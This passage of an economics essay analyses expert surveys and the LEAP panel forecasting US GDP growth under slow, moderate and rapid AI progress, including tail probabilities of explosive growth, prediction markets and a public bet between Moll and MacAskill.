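The same economists expect rapid AI progress to make the 2050 economy 25 per cent larger than in their all-things-considered forecast. That gap is only slightly larger than the one between their all-things-considered forecast and the official projection. Their forecasts look conservative compared with predictions of 15 or 30 per cent growth, but not compared with the official projection.

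Such differences matter soonest for budgets. According to Huxiu, a change of 0.1 points in annual labour productivity growth moves the cumulative federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years, so half a point would move it by around $1.5 trillion. That would not be enough to stabilise the debt, though. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that the CBO's director thinks stabilising it would take growth of 5–6 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has in mind. The economists' median forecast is below both figures, and their 90th percentile for the late 2040s is 5 per cent.

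### How the answers are combined

Karger and colleagues take the median of each group's 10th percentile forecasts, and do the same separately for the 50th and 90th percentiles. The economists' combination of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 per cent may therefore not match any one economist's forecast.

With this method, a typing error or one very strange answer hardly affects the result. But it can hide the views of a large minority. Suppose three of five forecasters give 1, 2.5 and 4 per cent as their percentiles, and the other two give 4, 8 and 14. The published result is 1, 2.5 and 4, which suggests a 10 per cent chance of growth above 4 per cent. Yet two of the five put that chance at 90 per cent, and the group's average is 42 per cent.

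The pooled distribution keeps this disagreement. The research team fitted a curve to each person's three percentiles and averaged the curves. For the economists' forecast to 2030, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the pooled distribution are 0.73 and 4.56 per cent. That range is about a quarter wider than the one between the published medians, 1.0 to 4.0 per cent, so the medians leave out some disagreement, but not much, for this group and period. The pooled forecasts for the late 2040s are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the period to 2030.

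Karger and colleagues still prefer the medians because earlier research on combining forecasts found that averaging the distributions of several well-calibrated people produces a badly calibrated one, usually because it is too wide. The medians are probably better for a single best forecast, but only the pooled version shows what the panel believes, including its minorities.

The medians also don't reflect how extreme an answer is. One economist, whose best guess for growth to 2030 was 3.5 per cent, saw at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by 2050 and so entered −100 as the 10th percentile for the late 2040s. The same economist entered 20 per cent for the best case, described as "material utopia for all". The group's published 10th percentile for that period is 0.4 per cent, and it would be the same if this economist had entered zero.

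## What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Economists might forecast 2.5 per cent growth only because they doubt that AI will become very capable. Karger and colleagues collected separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, which show whether that is the reason. Respondents read a description of AI at the end of 2030 in each scenario and estimated how likely each scenario was.

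### Three versions of 2030

The full descriptions run to several paragraphs each and cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. These are some of the capabilities in them:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Autonomous researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months |
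| Freelance programming | About half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
| Independent work | Well-defined errands of up to an hour | Operational projects that last several days | Running a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
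| Driving | No car that can drive everywhere | Cars that can drive wherever a person can | Cars that also drive off-road and are 99.9 per cent safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

A capability counts only if some AI system is about as reliable at the task as people who do it for a living. The computing must also cost no more than the 2025 salary of a suitable professional who spends the same amount of time on the task.

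The scenario descriptions don't specify how widely AI systems are used. Respondents were told to bear in mind that laws, social norms or slow reorganisation could keep a capable system out of most workplaces. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario therefore reflect both how widely they expect AI to be adopted and how they expect it to affect output once adopted.

The cost rule also allows a wide range of costs. An AI bookkeeper that costs as much as a human adds to the supply of bookkeepers but saves its first employer nothing, while one that costs a hundredth as much would probably spread far faster. Both satisfy the rule, so two economists who assume rapid progress may be imagining quite different economies.

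Each scenario also combines progress in software with progress in robotics. If by 2030 AI could run a company but not repair a sink, respondents would have to decide whether the moderate or the rapid scenario fitted better overall. A respondent could therefore give the rapid scenario a low probability and still think AI is likely to surpass people at office work.

### How likely each scenario is

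| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Median answer for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 10% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 10% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 19% |

The first three columns are averages, which differ little between groups. People who work on AI gave the rapid scenario a chance only two percentage points higher than economists did, and the public gave it the highest chance. Answers vary much more within each group. The middle half of economists, for instance, gave the rapid scenario a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent.

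Karger and colleagues summarise the economists' answer as a 14 per cent chance of exceptionally rapid progress, but the survey asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Respondents also saw the result of a June 2025 poll in which experts expected, on average, that 22.3 per cent of such a panel would choose "rapid".

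These two quantities can differ a lot. Someone certain that half the panel will choose "moderate" and a quarter will choose each of the other two options should answer 25 per cent to the June question, about shares, and zero to the later one, about the most common choice. So the economists' 14 per cent doesn't necessarily mean they were more sceptical than the experts in the earlier poll.

### Growth in each scenario

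The forecasts below are group medians for average annual growth in US real GDP. The last column shows the median 10th and 90th percentiles, which respondents gave only for the rapid scenario and their all-things-considered forecasts.

| Group and period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.2 to 5.5% |
| AI experts, 2025–2030 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.2 to 6.5% |
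| Superforecasters, 2025–2030 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.0 to 6.0% |
| General public, 2025–2030 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.0 to 6.0% |
| Economists, 2045–2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts, 2045–2050 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2050 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public, 2045–2050 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

If AI progress is rapid, economists expect growth to be 0.8 percentage points higher than in their all-things-considered forecast for the years to 2030, and 1.0 point higher for the late 2040s. Compared with the slow scenario, their forecast is 1.3 points higher for the first period and 1.5 points higher for the second. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways.

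The first set of forecasts is less surprising than it looks because it covers a period that ends at the beginning of 2030, while the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of that year. The 3.3 per cent therefore applies to years when companies are still developing these systems, and much of the extra growth in those years might come from building data centres and power plants.

The second period has the opposite problem, because it starts fourteen years after the date the scenarios describe. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case, but at different times. For a forecaster with this view, the gap between the slow and rapid columns in the late 2040s mostly reflects how early AI reaches that level.

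Economists' growth forecasts are higher but less certain if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions for growth to 2030. In the rapid scenario, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 1.21 to 6.42 per cent, more than a third wider than in the all-things-considered forecast. For the late 2040s, the 90th percentile is 8.43 per cent. The lower end hardly improves. Even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks, the typical economist still sees a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 1 per cent or less in the late 2040s. Some had in mind mass exit from the workforce, social unrest or catastrophe.

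### Compared with the postwar boom

Growth averaged 4.06 per cent in 1951–1973. For the late 2040s, economists forecast growth about half a percentage point below that average, superforecasters forecast almost the same rate, and AI experts forecast a rate more than a percentage point higher. The study's abstract gives growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario, which is the median for economists and AI experts combined.

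Even under the economists' forecast, output per person would grow faster than it did during the boom. Output per person grew by about 2.6 per cent a year in those decades, while the population grew by roughly 1.4 per cent. If the population grows by 0.3 per cent a year in the late 2040s, total growth of 3.5 per cent would mean growth of about 3.2 per cent per person.

The economists' productivity forecasts are much bolder than their GDP forecasts. In the rapid scenario, they expect TFP to grow by 2.0 per cent a year up to 2030 and by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. The later rate is 1.5 points above the recent average, an increase well over twice the boost from the computer boom of the 1990s. They also expect output per hour to grow by 4.0 per cent a year in the late 2040s, 1.5 points more than in their all-things-considered forecast.

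Economists expect GDP growth to rise by only 1.0 point, probably because they also expect many people to stop working. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 is 55.0 per cent in the rapid scenario and 59.2 per cent in the slow one. Karger and colleagues put the difference at about 10 million people. If output per hour grows by 4.0 per cent a year and output by 3.5 per cent, total hours worked must fall by about half a per cent a year, so part of AI's productivity gain would lead to less work instead of more output.

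Individual answers show the same link. About a quarter of the economists forecast growth of at least 5 per cent to 2030 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 46.6 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the other economists. The economists who expect the most growth therefore seem to be imagining AI that replaces workers on a large scale, while those nearer the median seem to imagine AI that is closer to a very good tool for workers to use.

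### How firm the group differences are

The AI experts' median forecast is 5.3 per cent growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. A quarter of them forecast 10 per cent or more, while a quarter of the economists forecast 4.5 per cent or more. This is the widest gap between the groups in the growth forecasts.

That figure is uncertain, however. It comes from 47 AI experts, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 7.0 per cent. Later in the survey, respondents forecast growth in the rapid scenario again, this time assuming that the government adopted none of six policies, such as a basic income or a tax on computing, by the end of 2026. The AI experts' median for the late 2040s fell by 1.5 points to 3.8 per cent, the same as the superforecasters' and only half a point above the economists' 3.3. Few people would expect the policy assumption to affect growth much two decades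 later. The two medians also come from slightly different sets of people, because the first leaves out some inconsistent answers, but that can hardly account for the drop. Many AI experts may not have had a settled number in mind.

The economists' median for the late 2040s is 3.5 per cent with weighting by experience and continent, and 4.0 per cent without it. The experienced and North American economists, whose answers get more weight, therefore seem to expect less from rapid AI.

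### Why the overall forecast stays near 2.5 per cent

The economists' scenario forecasts fit their all-things-considered forecast well. Multiplying the growth forecast for 2025–2030 in each scenario by the average probability of that scenario gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which is the median they gave. The same sum for the late 2040s comes to 2.6 per cent, against a stated 2.5.

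The sum need not match the stated medians this closely. The rule behind it holds for one person's average forecasts, but this calculation multiplies a group's average probabilities by the medians of its members' median forecasts. The match is worse for the AI experts, whose scenario forecasts imply growth of 2.8 per cent up to 2030 and 3.7 per cent in the late 2040s, compared with stated medians of 2.5 and 3.0 per cent. One plausible reason is that a modest chance of very high growth raises an average but hardly moves a median.

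The research team's checks for contradictory answers were loose. One test compared each person's overall forecast with the figure implied by their scenario forecasts, and flagged the answer only if the gap was more than five times the overall forecast. An overall forecast of 2.5 per cent would have passed unless the scenarios implied more than 15 per cent. A stricter test required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts, and the team excluded answers that still failed it after any revisions.

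An answer that passes both tests can still be hard to reconcile with the explanation given for it. One economist expected growth of about 2, 3 and 4 per cent in the three scenarios and 3.5 per cent overall, citing "some weight" on rapid progress. If these figures are averages, they are consistent only if the rapid scenario has at least a 50 per cent chance.

The arithmetic shows that economists as a group did not overlook the rapid scenario when they gave their low overall forecast. The scenario has little effect on that forecast because they expect growth in it to be only 0.8 percentage points higher. If they became certain of rapid progress, their forecast for 2025–2030 would rise to just 3.3 per cent.

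Suppose instead that the average forecast were 5 per cent, with a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress. The slow and moderate scenarios contribute 2.0 points (0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6), so the rapid scenario would have to contribute the other 3.0. Growth in that scenario would need to be 3.0 / 0.14, or about 21 per cent a year, which would multiply output by 2.6 in five years.

The required growth falls quickly as the probability rises. The table keeps the economists' forecasts for the other two scenarios and their relative odds.

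| Chance of rapid progress | Growth it must bring for an average of 5% |
|---|---|
| 14% | 21% |
| 23% | 14% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 5% |

All of this concerns the average. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance could expect it to bring growth of 21 or even 100 per cent and still report a *median* near trend. Only the conditional forecasts show that the typical economist in the survey does not expect rapid progress to bring such high growth.

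### A monthly panel with more AI specialists

LEAP, the monthly expert survey, has used the same scenarios with a different mix of people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises LEAP, also helped to run the study by Karger and colleagues, and several researchers worked on both. LEAP therefore tests whether the results depend on who answers, but it is a much weaker test of how the questions were designed.

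*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The early surveys included 68 economists, most of them professors, and 76 people from industry, of whom 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

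The surveys began in June 2025, and each covers one theme, such as scientific discovery or robotics. As in the economists' study, experts give percentile forecasts and written reasons. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far less than participants spent on that study, but the project can track how the same people's forecasts change as AI changes.

In those early surveys, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent. Murphy and colleagues also found that forecasts from economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists differed only slightly, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. These forecasts were mainly about what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it.

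Growth is a different matter. LEAP's February 2026 survey, a shortened version of the economists' one, produced these median answers:

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | US growth if rapid, 2025–2030 | US growth if rapid, 2045–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
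| General public | 20% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the median economist in the longer study did, but they expected almost the same growth from it. Computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did but expected two percentage points more growth from it by 2030. LEAP's higher probabilities may reflect who its members are or when they were asked, since the longer study had started collecting answers four months earlier. Either way, the difference would have little effect on the economists' overall growth forecast, because adding ten points to the chance of a scenario in which growth is one point higher raises the average by only a tenth of a point.

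### Rich and developing economies

LEAP asked about growth again between 16 June and 7 July 2026, this time for groups of countries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050. They have grown by about 2 per cent a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10 per cent.

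These figures are for all the experts together. In the February survey, the median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was also 5 per cent among all experts, but 4 per cent among economists. If the gap was the same in June, the economists' median for advanced economies would have been about 4 per cent. That would still be a large acceleration, particularly because the advanced economies include countries in Europe and East Asia that have grown more slowly than the United States.

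The median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6 per cent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11 per cent. The median forecast is higher than the 4.4 per cent growth of 2025 but about the same as in the 2000s, when these economies grew by nearly 6 per cent a year.

Some respondents argued that AI would block the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs into factories and offices. Others expected robots to bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Both arguments depend on AI lowering the value of cheap labour, the main thing many poorer countries can offer investors.

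The forecasts imply that developing economies would still grow faster than advanced ones, but by a much smaller margin. If developing economies grow at 4.4 per cent and advanced ones at 2 per cent, developing economies' total output doubles relative to that of advanced economies in about 30 years. At 6 and 5 per cent, it takes more than 70. World growth would be between 5 and 6 per cent. That is within the 4–6 per cent band offered to the European panel in 2023 as an answer for AI's effect over a decade, and about a fifth of the rate that counts as explosive.

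## The probability of growth above 10, 15 or 30 per cent

Karger and colleagues asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth, not for the probability of growth above 10, 15 or 30 per cent. For the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median answers were 1.0, 3.5 and 7.0 per cent. A forecaster who gives those three numbers sees a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent. All of that 10 per cent could fall on growth between 7 and 8 per cent, or all of it on growth above 30 per cent, so her probability of growth above 10 per cent could be anything from zero to 10 per cent.

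### From three percentiles to one probability

Estimating the probability of growth above 10 per cent from these answers requires an assumption about the shape of the curve between and beyond them. The simplest choice is a normal curve, whose 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. Here they are 6 points apart, so the standard deviation is 6 / 2.56 = 2.34 points. No normal curve passes through all three of the economists' answers, because they are slightly lopsided (the 90th percentile is 3.5 points above the 50th, and the 10th is 2.5 points below it). The closest fit has a mean of 3.8 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent is (10 − 3.8) / 2.34, or about 2.6, standard deviations above that mean, so under this curve the probability of growth above 10 per cent is 0.4 per cent.

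A lognormal curve, which is lopsided, fits better. When shifted so that it can take negative values, it passes through all three answers exactly and gives a 1.7 per cent chance of growth above 10 per cent, four times the chance on the normal curve. The chance of growth above 15 per cent is about one in a million on the normal curve and one in 1,400 on the lognormal. For growth above 30 per cent, the lognormal gives one in 18 million, and the normal curve gives a probability with 28 zeros after the decimal point.

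Nobody who wrote "7.0" meant either of those last two figures. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve this far beyond the 90th percentile. An economist who gives explosive growth a one-in-fifty chance could have written the same three numbers as one who thinks it impossible.

### What the pooled answers imply

The median answers also leave out the people who expect much more than the median. The pooled distribution, which averages a fitted curve for each person, includes them. These are the shares of it that lie above 10 per cent average annual growth in US GDP:

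| Group | 2025–2030, all things considered | 2025–2030, rapid | 2045–2050, all things considered | 2045–2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled chance of growth above 10 per cent in the late 2040s is 5.0 per cent, about twelve times the 0.4 per cent that the normal curve gives for the median answers. A quarter of the economists gave a 90th percentile of 10 per cent or more, so each of them sees at least a one-in-ten chance of growth that fast. Together they should account for at least 2.5 of the 5.0 percentage points.

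Without the assumption of rapid progress, the economists' chance of growth above 10 per cent a year falls to 0.9 per cent. Most of that comes from the rapid scenario. They give rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and, if it happens, growth above 10 per cent a 5.0 per cent chance, which together contribute 0.7 percentage points. The same pooled forecast gives a 7.2 per cent chance that average growth in the late 2040s will be below zero, about eight times the chance of growth above 10 per cent.

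The zeros for the first period are less surprising given that an economy that grew by 2 per cent in 2025 would have to grow by about 12 per cent in each of the next four years to average 10 per cent over all five.

The shares for AI experts look too low. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them gave a median of 10 per cent or more for the late 2040s, and those people alone should contribute at least 12.5 percentage points, more than the 10.4 for the whole group. The all-things-considered share also looks too low, because a quarter of them put the 90th percentile at 10 per cent or more, which should contribute at least 2.5 points, not 1.4. Part of the shortfall is probably due to the normal curves that Karger and colleagues fitted, which tend to understate the upper end of a lopsided forecast. In the rapid scenario, they also gave more weight to people who thought the scenario likely, and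 the pooled chart leaves out two of the 47 AI experts. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, but not high enough for the group to expect growth above 10 per cent.

None of this gives a chance of growth above 15 or 30 per cent, because Karger and colleagues capped the pooled distributions at 10. The cap treats 12 per cent growth and 100 per cent growth alike. They note that some experts forecast growth well above it. (They also write that the AI experts' 90th percentile reaches the cap in both periods. That fits the 10.4 per cent for the late 2040s, but not the 3.5 per cent for the years to 2030.)

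A quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at 15.9 per cent or more if progress is rapid. Each of them therefore gives at least a 10 per cent chance of growth above 15 per cent in that scenario, which makes the whole group's average chance at least 2.5 per cent. For economists the corresponding quartile is 10.0 per cent, so the same calculation gives no minimum for their chance of growth above 15 per cent. Karger and colleagues write that no group forecasts anything like growth of 30 per cent. This is true of the medians, but their survey could not show whether many respondents give it a 1 or 2 per cent chance.

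LEAP's February 2026 survey gives similar results. The median 90th-percentile forecast for growth in the late 2040s in the rapid scenario was 7.1 per cent among economists, 9.8 per cent among computer scientists and 10.1 per cent among AI industry and policy experts. A typical member of the last two groups therefore sees roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth above 10 per cent if AI progress is rapid.

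### Earlier forecasts of extreme outcomes

Before the current wave of AI, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus combined an expert survey with statistical projections in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018). Their median forecast for growth in world output per person was 2.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

An average over ninety years can include several years of explosive growth. If output per person grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years and 2.1 per cent in the other eighty, the average would be 4.9 per cent. A normal curve based on the 2018 figures puts the chance of an average that high at about 0.6 per cent. But three years at 30 per cent would raise the average only to 2.9 per cent, well inside the ordinary range. The 2018 figures therefore make a long period of explosive growth unlikely but are compatible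 with a short one.

Asking directly for small probabilities has problems of its own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of global disasters. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 9 per cent. (Superforecasters aren't always the more cautious group. In the rapid scenario they give growth above 10 per cent slightly better odds than economists do.)

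In a related survey of the public, mentioned in a discussion under the announcement, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a thousand, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Even a tiny fraction of that effect would matter here, because a 10 per cent chance is only about eleven times the economists' 0.9 per cent.

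### Forecasts that start from AI

People who start from AI capabilities have mostly considered 30 per cent growth in the world economy. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on the period to 2100, Davidson described two historical trends that suggest very different odds. Growth per person in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years, which makes 30 per cent growth look very unlikely. But world growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, so a further acceleration would have precedents.

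Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that AI will automate most work and that explosive growth will follow. Karger and colleagues cite the figure as the chance of explosive growth *if* someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. But if the chance of both happening is 50 per cent, the chance of explosive growth once such AI exists must be higher.

In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65 per cent, conditional on AI automating the vast majority of the tasks people do now. The economist Matt Clancy thought growth would very likely pick up but put the probability of explosive growth at only 10 to 20 per cent, with most of that probability on rates near the lower end of what counts as explosive. To illustrate the scale, Clancy described growth in output per person jumping from 2 to 20 per cent a year. Ten years at the higher rate would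 bring about as much progress as ninety years at the old one.

There are also prediction markets on the question. Matthew Barnett, who has a bet with Bryan Caplan on the outcome, opened one on Manifold, where traders use play money. In *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, traders bet on whether world output in any year before 2043 will exceed 130 per cent of its highest earlier level. They have put the chance at 45 per cent, and at 36 per cent in a version with a 2040 deadline.

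The table lists these forecasts beside the survey results. Only rows with the same letter are directly comparable, because they use the same growth threshold and condition.

| Forecaster | Growth | Period | Condition | Chance | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, pooled | US GDP, average above 10% | 2045–2050 | None | 0.9% | A |
| AI experts, pooled | US GDP, average above 10% | 2045–2050 | None | 1.4% | A |
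| Economists, pooled | US GDP, average above 10% | 2045–2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 5.0% | B |
| AI experts, pooled | US GDP, average above 10% | 2045–2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10.4% | B |
| Clancy | "Explosive" | No deadline | AI does most human tasks | 10–20% | C |
| Besiroglu | "Explosive" | No deadline | AI does most human tasks | 65% | C |
| Manifold traders | World output, above 30% in a year | Before 2040 | None | 36% | D |
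| Manifold traders | World output, above 30% in a year | Before 2043 | None | 45% | D |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output, above 30% in a year | By 2100 | None | About 50% | D |
| Moll–MacAskill bet | US GDP per person, at least 15% in a year | By end of 2033 | None | 20% (break-even) | None |

Clancy's estimate for explosive growth is two to four times the pooled economists' 5.0 per cent, even though the economists' figure is for a lower threshold. One reason may be that Clancy and Besiroglu assumed that AI actually does most of the work, whereas the rapid scenario assumes only that AI *could* do it, so respondents were free to expect that companies would be slow to use it. The debate also set no deadline, while the survey asked about one five-year window.

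The Manifold prices are much harder to reconcile with the survey. Someone who accepted both would see a 45 per cent chance that world output grows by more than 30 per cent in some year before 2043, but only a 0.9 per cent chance that US growth averages more than 10 per cent in the late 2040s. They would have to think that in at least 98 of every 100 such booms, US growth would either have fallen back below 10 per cent by the late 2040s or never have reached it. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds, by contrast, are compatible with the survey, since most of that probability could fall between 2050 and 2100.

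I wouldn't put much weight on the Manifold prices, though. -- 

Traders risk only play money, and someone who thinks a price is wrong has to wait until the 2040s to profit. A commenter on the market's page wrote that such growth "would be the end of humankind", and anyone who believes that has little reason to buy.

Models and scenarios show what growth would follow from certain assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are. With its default settings, Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, a result that Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15 per cent a year. In its "modest" scenario,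 AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The paper's summary gives no probability for either scenario.

Some of the best-known predictions from AI insiders don't have probabilities either. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that the coming decade "could see" growth of 30 per cent a year or more, which is compatible with a chance of 5 per cent or 80 per cent. They also quote advice from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

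Moll and Imas suspect that people would give lower numbers if they first asked themselves how much richer the economy will be in fifteen years. Twice as rich sounds like a lot but takes growth of only 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make the economy ten times as large in fifteen years and a hundred times as large in thirty. None of the forecasts in the table came from a question asked that way, so it is unclear how much difference it would make.

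### A bet at four to one

In August 2026 Moll put money on this view. After two days of negotiation on X, Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed on a bet about whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. Three other people joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms as three separate bets between pairs:

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
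|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The bet uses the official quarterly figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The fast-growth side wins as soon as output per person in any quarter is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, where the peak is the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. If *y* is real GDP per person and *Q* is the quarter in question, the condition is

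*y*(*Q*) / max{*y*(*s*) : *s* ≤ *Q* − 4} ≥ 1.15

In an economy that has not had a recession, the previous peak is the level four quarters earlier, and the condition is ordinary growth of 15 per cent over a year. After a slump, the clause makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 96 a year later. That is growth of 20 per cent, but it doesn't count because output is still below its old peak. To win, the fast-growth side would need output to reach 115, which is 44 per cent above the bottom of the slump. Moll's post on this clause was about recoveries like the one after the Covid recession.

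The bet will use output per human even if official statistics someday count AI systems as part of the population. If growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties will wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions will not reopen a settled bet.

The bet's test is easier to pass than the survey's in that a single year of very fast growth is enough, while the survey's figures are averages over five years. But the bet also sets a higher threshold and an earlier deadline, which make its test harder. Its last four years, 2030 to 2033, fall between the survey's two windows.

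### What the odds say about the bettors

At four to one, a one-dollar bet on fast growth breaks even on average if the chance *p* of fast growth is 20 per cent, the solution to 4*p* = 1 − *p*. In the simplest reading, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher than that and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

Both sides could expect to profit across a very wide range of probabilities. If Moll thinks the chance is 2 per cent, the expected profit is 0.98 × $10,000 − 0.02 × $40,000 = $9,000. At 15 per cent it is $2,500. Moll's description of growth above 10 per cent as "extremely unlikely" in the next 10–15 years suggests a figure much closer to 2 per cent. MacAskill would expect to gain $2,500 at a chance of 25 per cent and $20,000 at 60 per cent.

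Even the 20 per cent boundary is approximate, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. The stakes rise with consumer prices, which protects the winners against inflation but not against this effect. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. If incomes in the fast-growth world are 15 per cent higher than in the slow one, MacAskill's side needs a 22 per cent chance of fast growth to break even. If incomes are twice as high, it needs 33 per cent. The same effect makes Moll's side more willing to bet, since they would pay out only in the fast-growth world, where they could easily afford it.

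Caplan and Barnett dealt with part of this problem by tying their stakes to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. A stake that grows with the stock market would probably keep more of its value in a boom.

MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival, so their value depends on how useful such a donation would be once explosive growth has begun. It might be more useful than ever, or it might come too late. Nobody has put money aside, and the bet rests on the parties' reputations. Anyone who thinks explosive growth might come with a catastrophe also has to allow for the chance that nobody will survive to pay.

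The odds are not a market price, because only five people agreed to them, and Ho alone put up $200,000 of the $240,000 against fast growth. Some of the five may have accepted worse odds than they wanted in order to have a public test. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the disagreement genuine and important, and would side with Moll. That adds one more economist who thinks the chance is below about 20 per cent, but it doesn't show whether the chance is nearer 15 per cent or 1 per cent.

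## The arguments from capable AI to modest growth

Karger and colleagues used language models to find and tag the reasons in respondents' written explanations, and checked the list by hand. For GDP, the most common themes were productivity gains from automation, past growth rates, slow adoption, economic and political obstacles to growth, extreme outcomes in the rapid scenario, and an ageing or shrinking workforce. Karger and colleagues don't report how many economists mentioned each theme, but they do report that the reason economists gave most often for expecting only modest growth from a transformative technology was that such technologies spread slowly and unevenly.

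Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates, which were not a leading reason in any other group. AI policy researchers wrote about an investment bubble more often than others did. People with low forecasts wrote more about headwinds and less about the extremes of the rapid scenario.

Bottlenecks dominate the recent theoretical work but were not a separate theme in the economists' arguments. Some economists raised them when discussing uneven adoption, expecting smaller gains where human labour limits production. Yet the bottleneck argument is the only one that implies a limit on what AI can add, however good it becomes at other tasks.

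### How one scarce input limits output

A bottleneck is a task or input that AI does not improve and that limits total output. Suppose output *Y* needs two inputs: *X*, the work that AI can do, and *Z*, the work that only people can do. Economists often combine them like this:

*Y* = (*aX*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*Z*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

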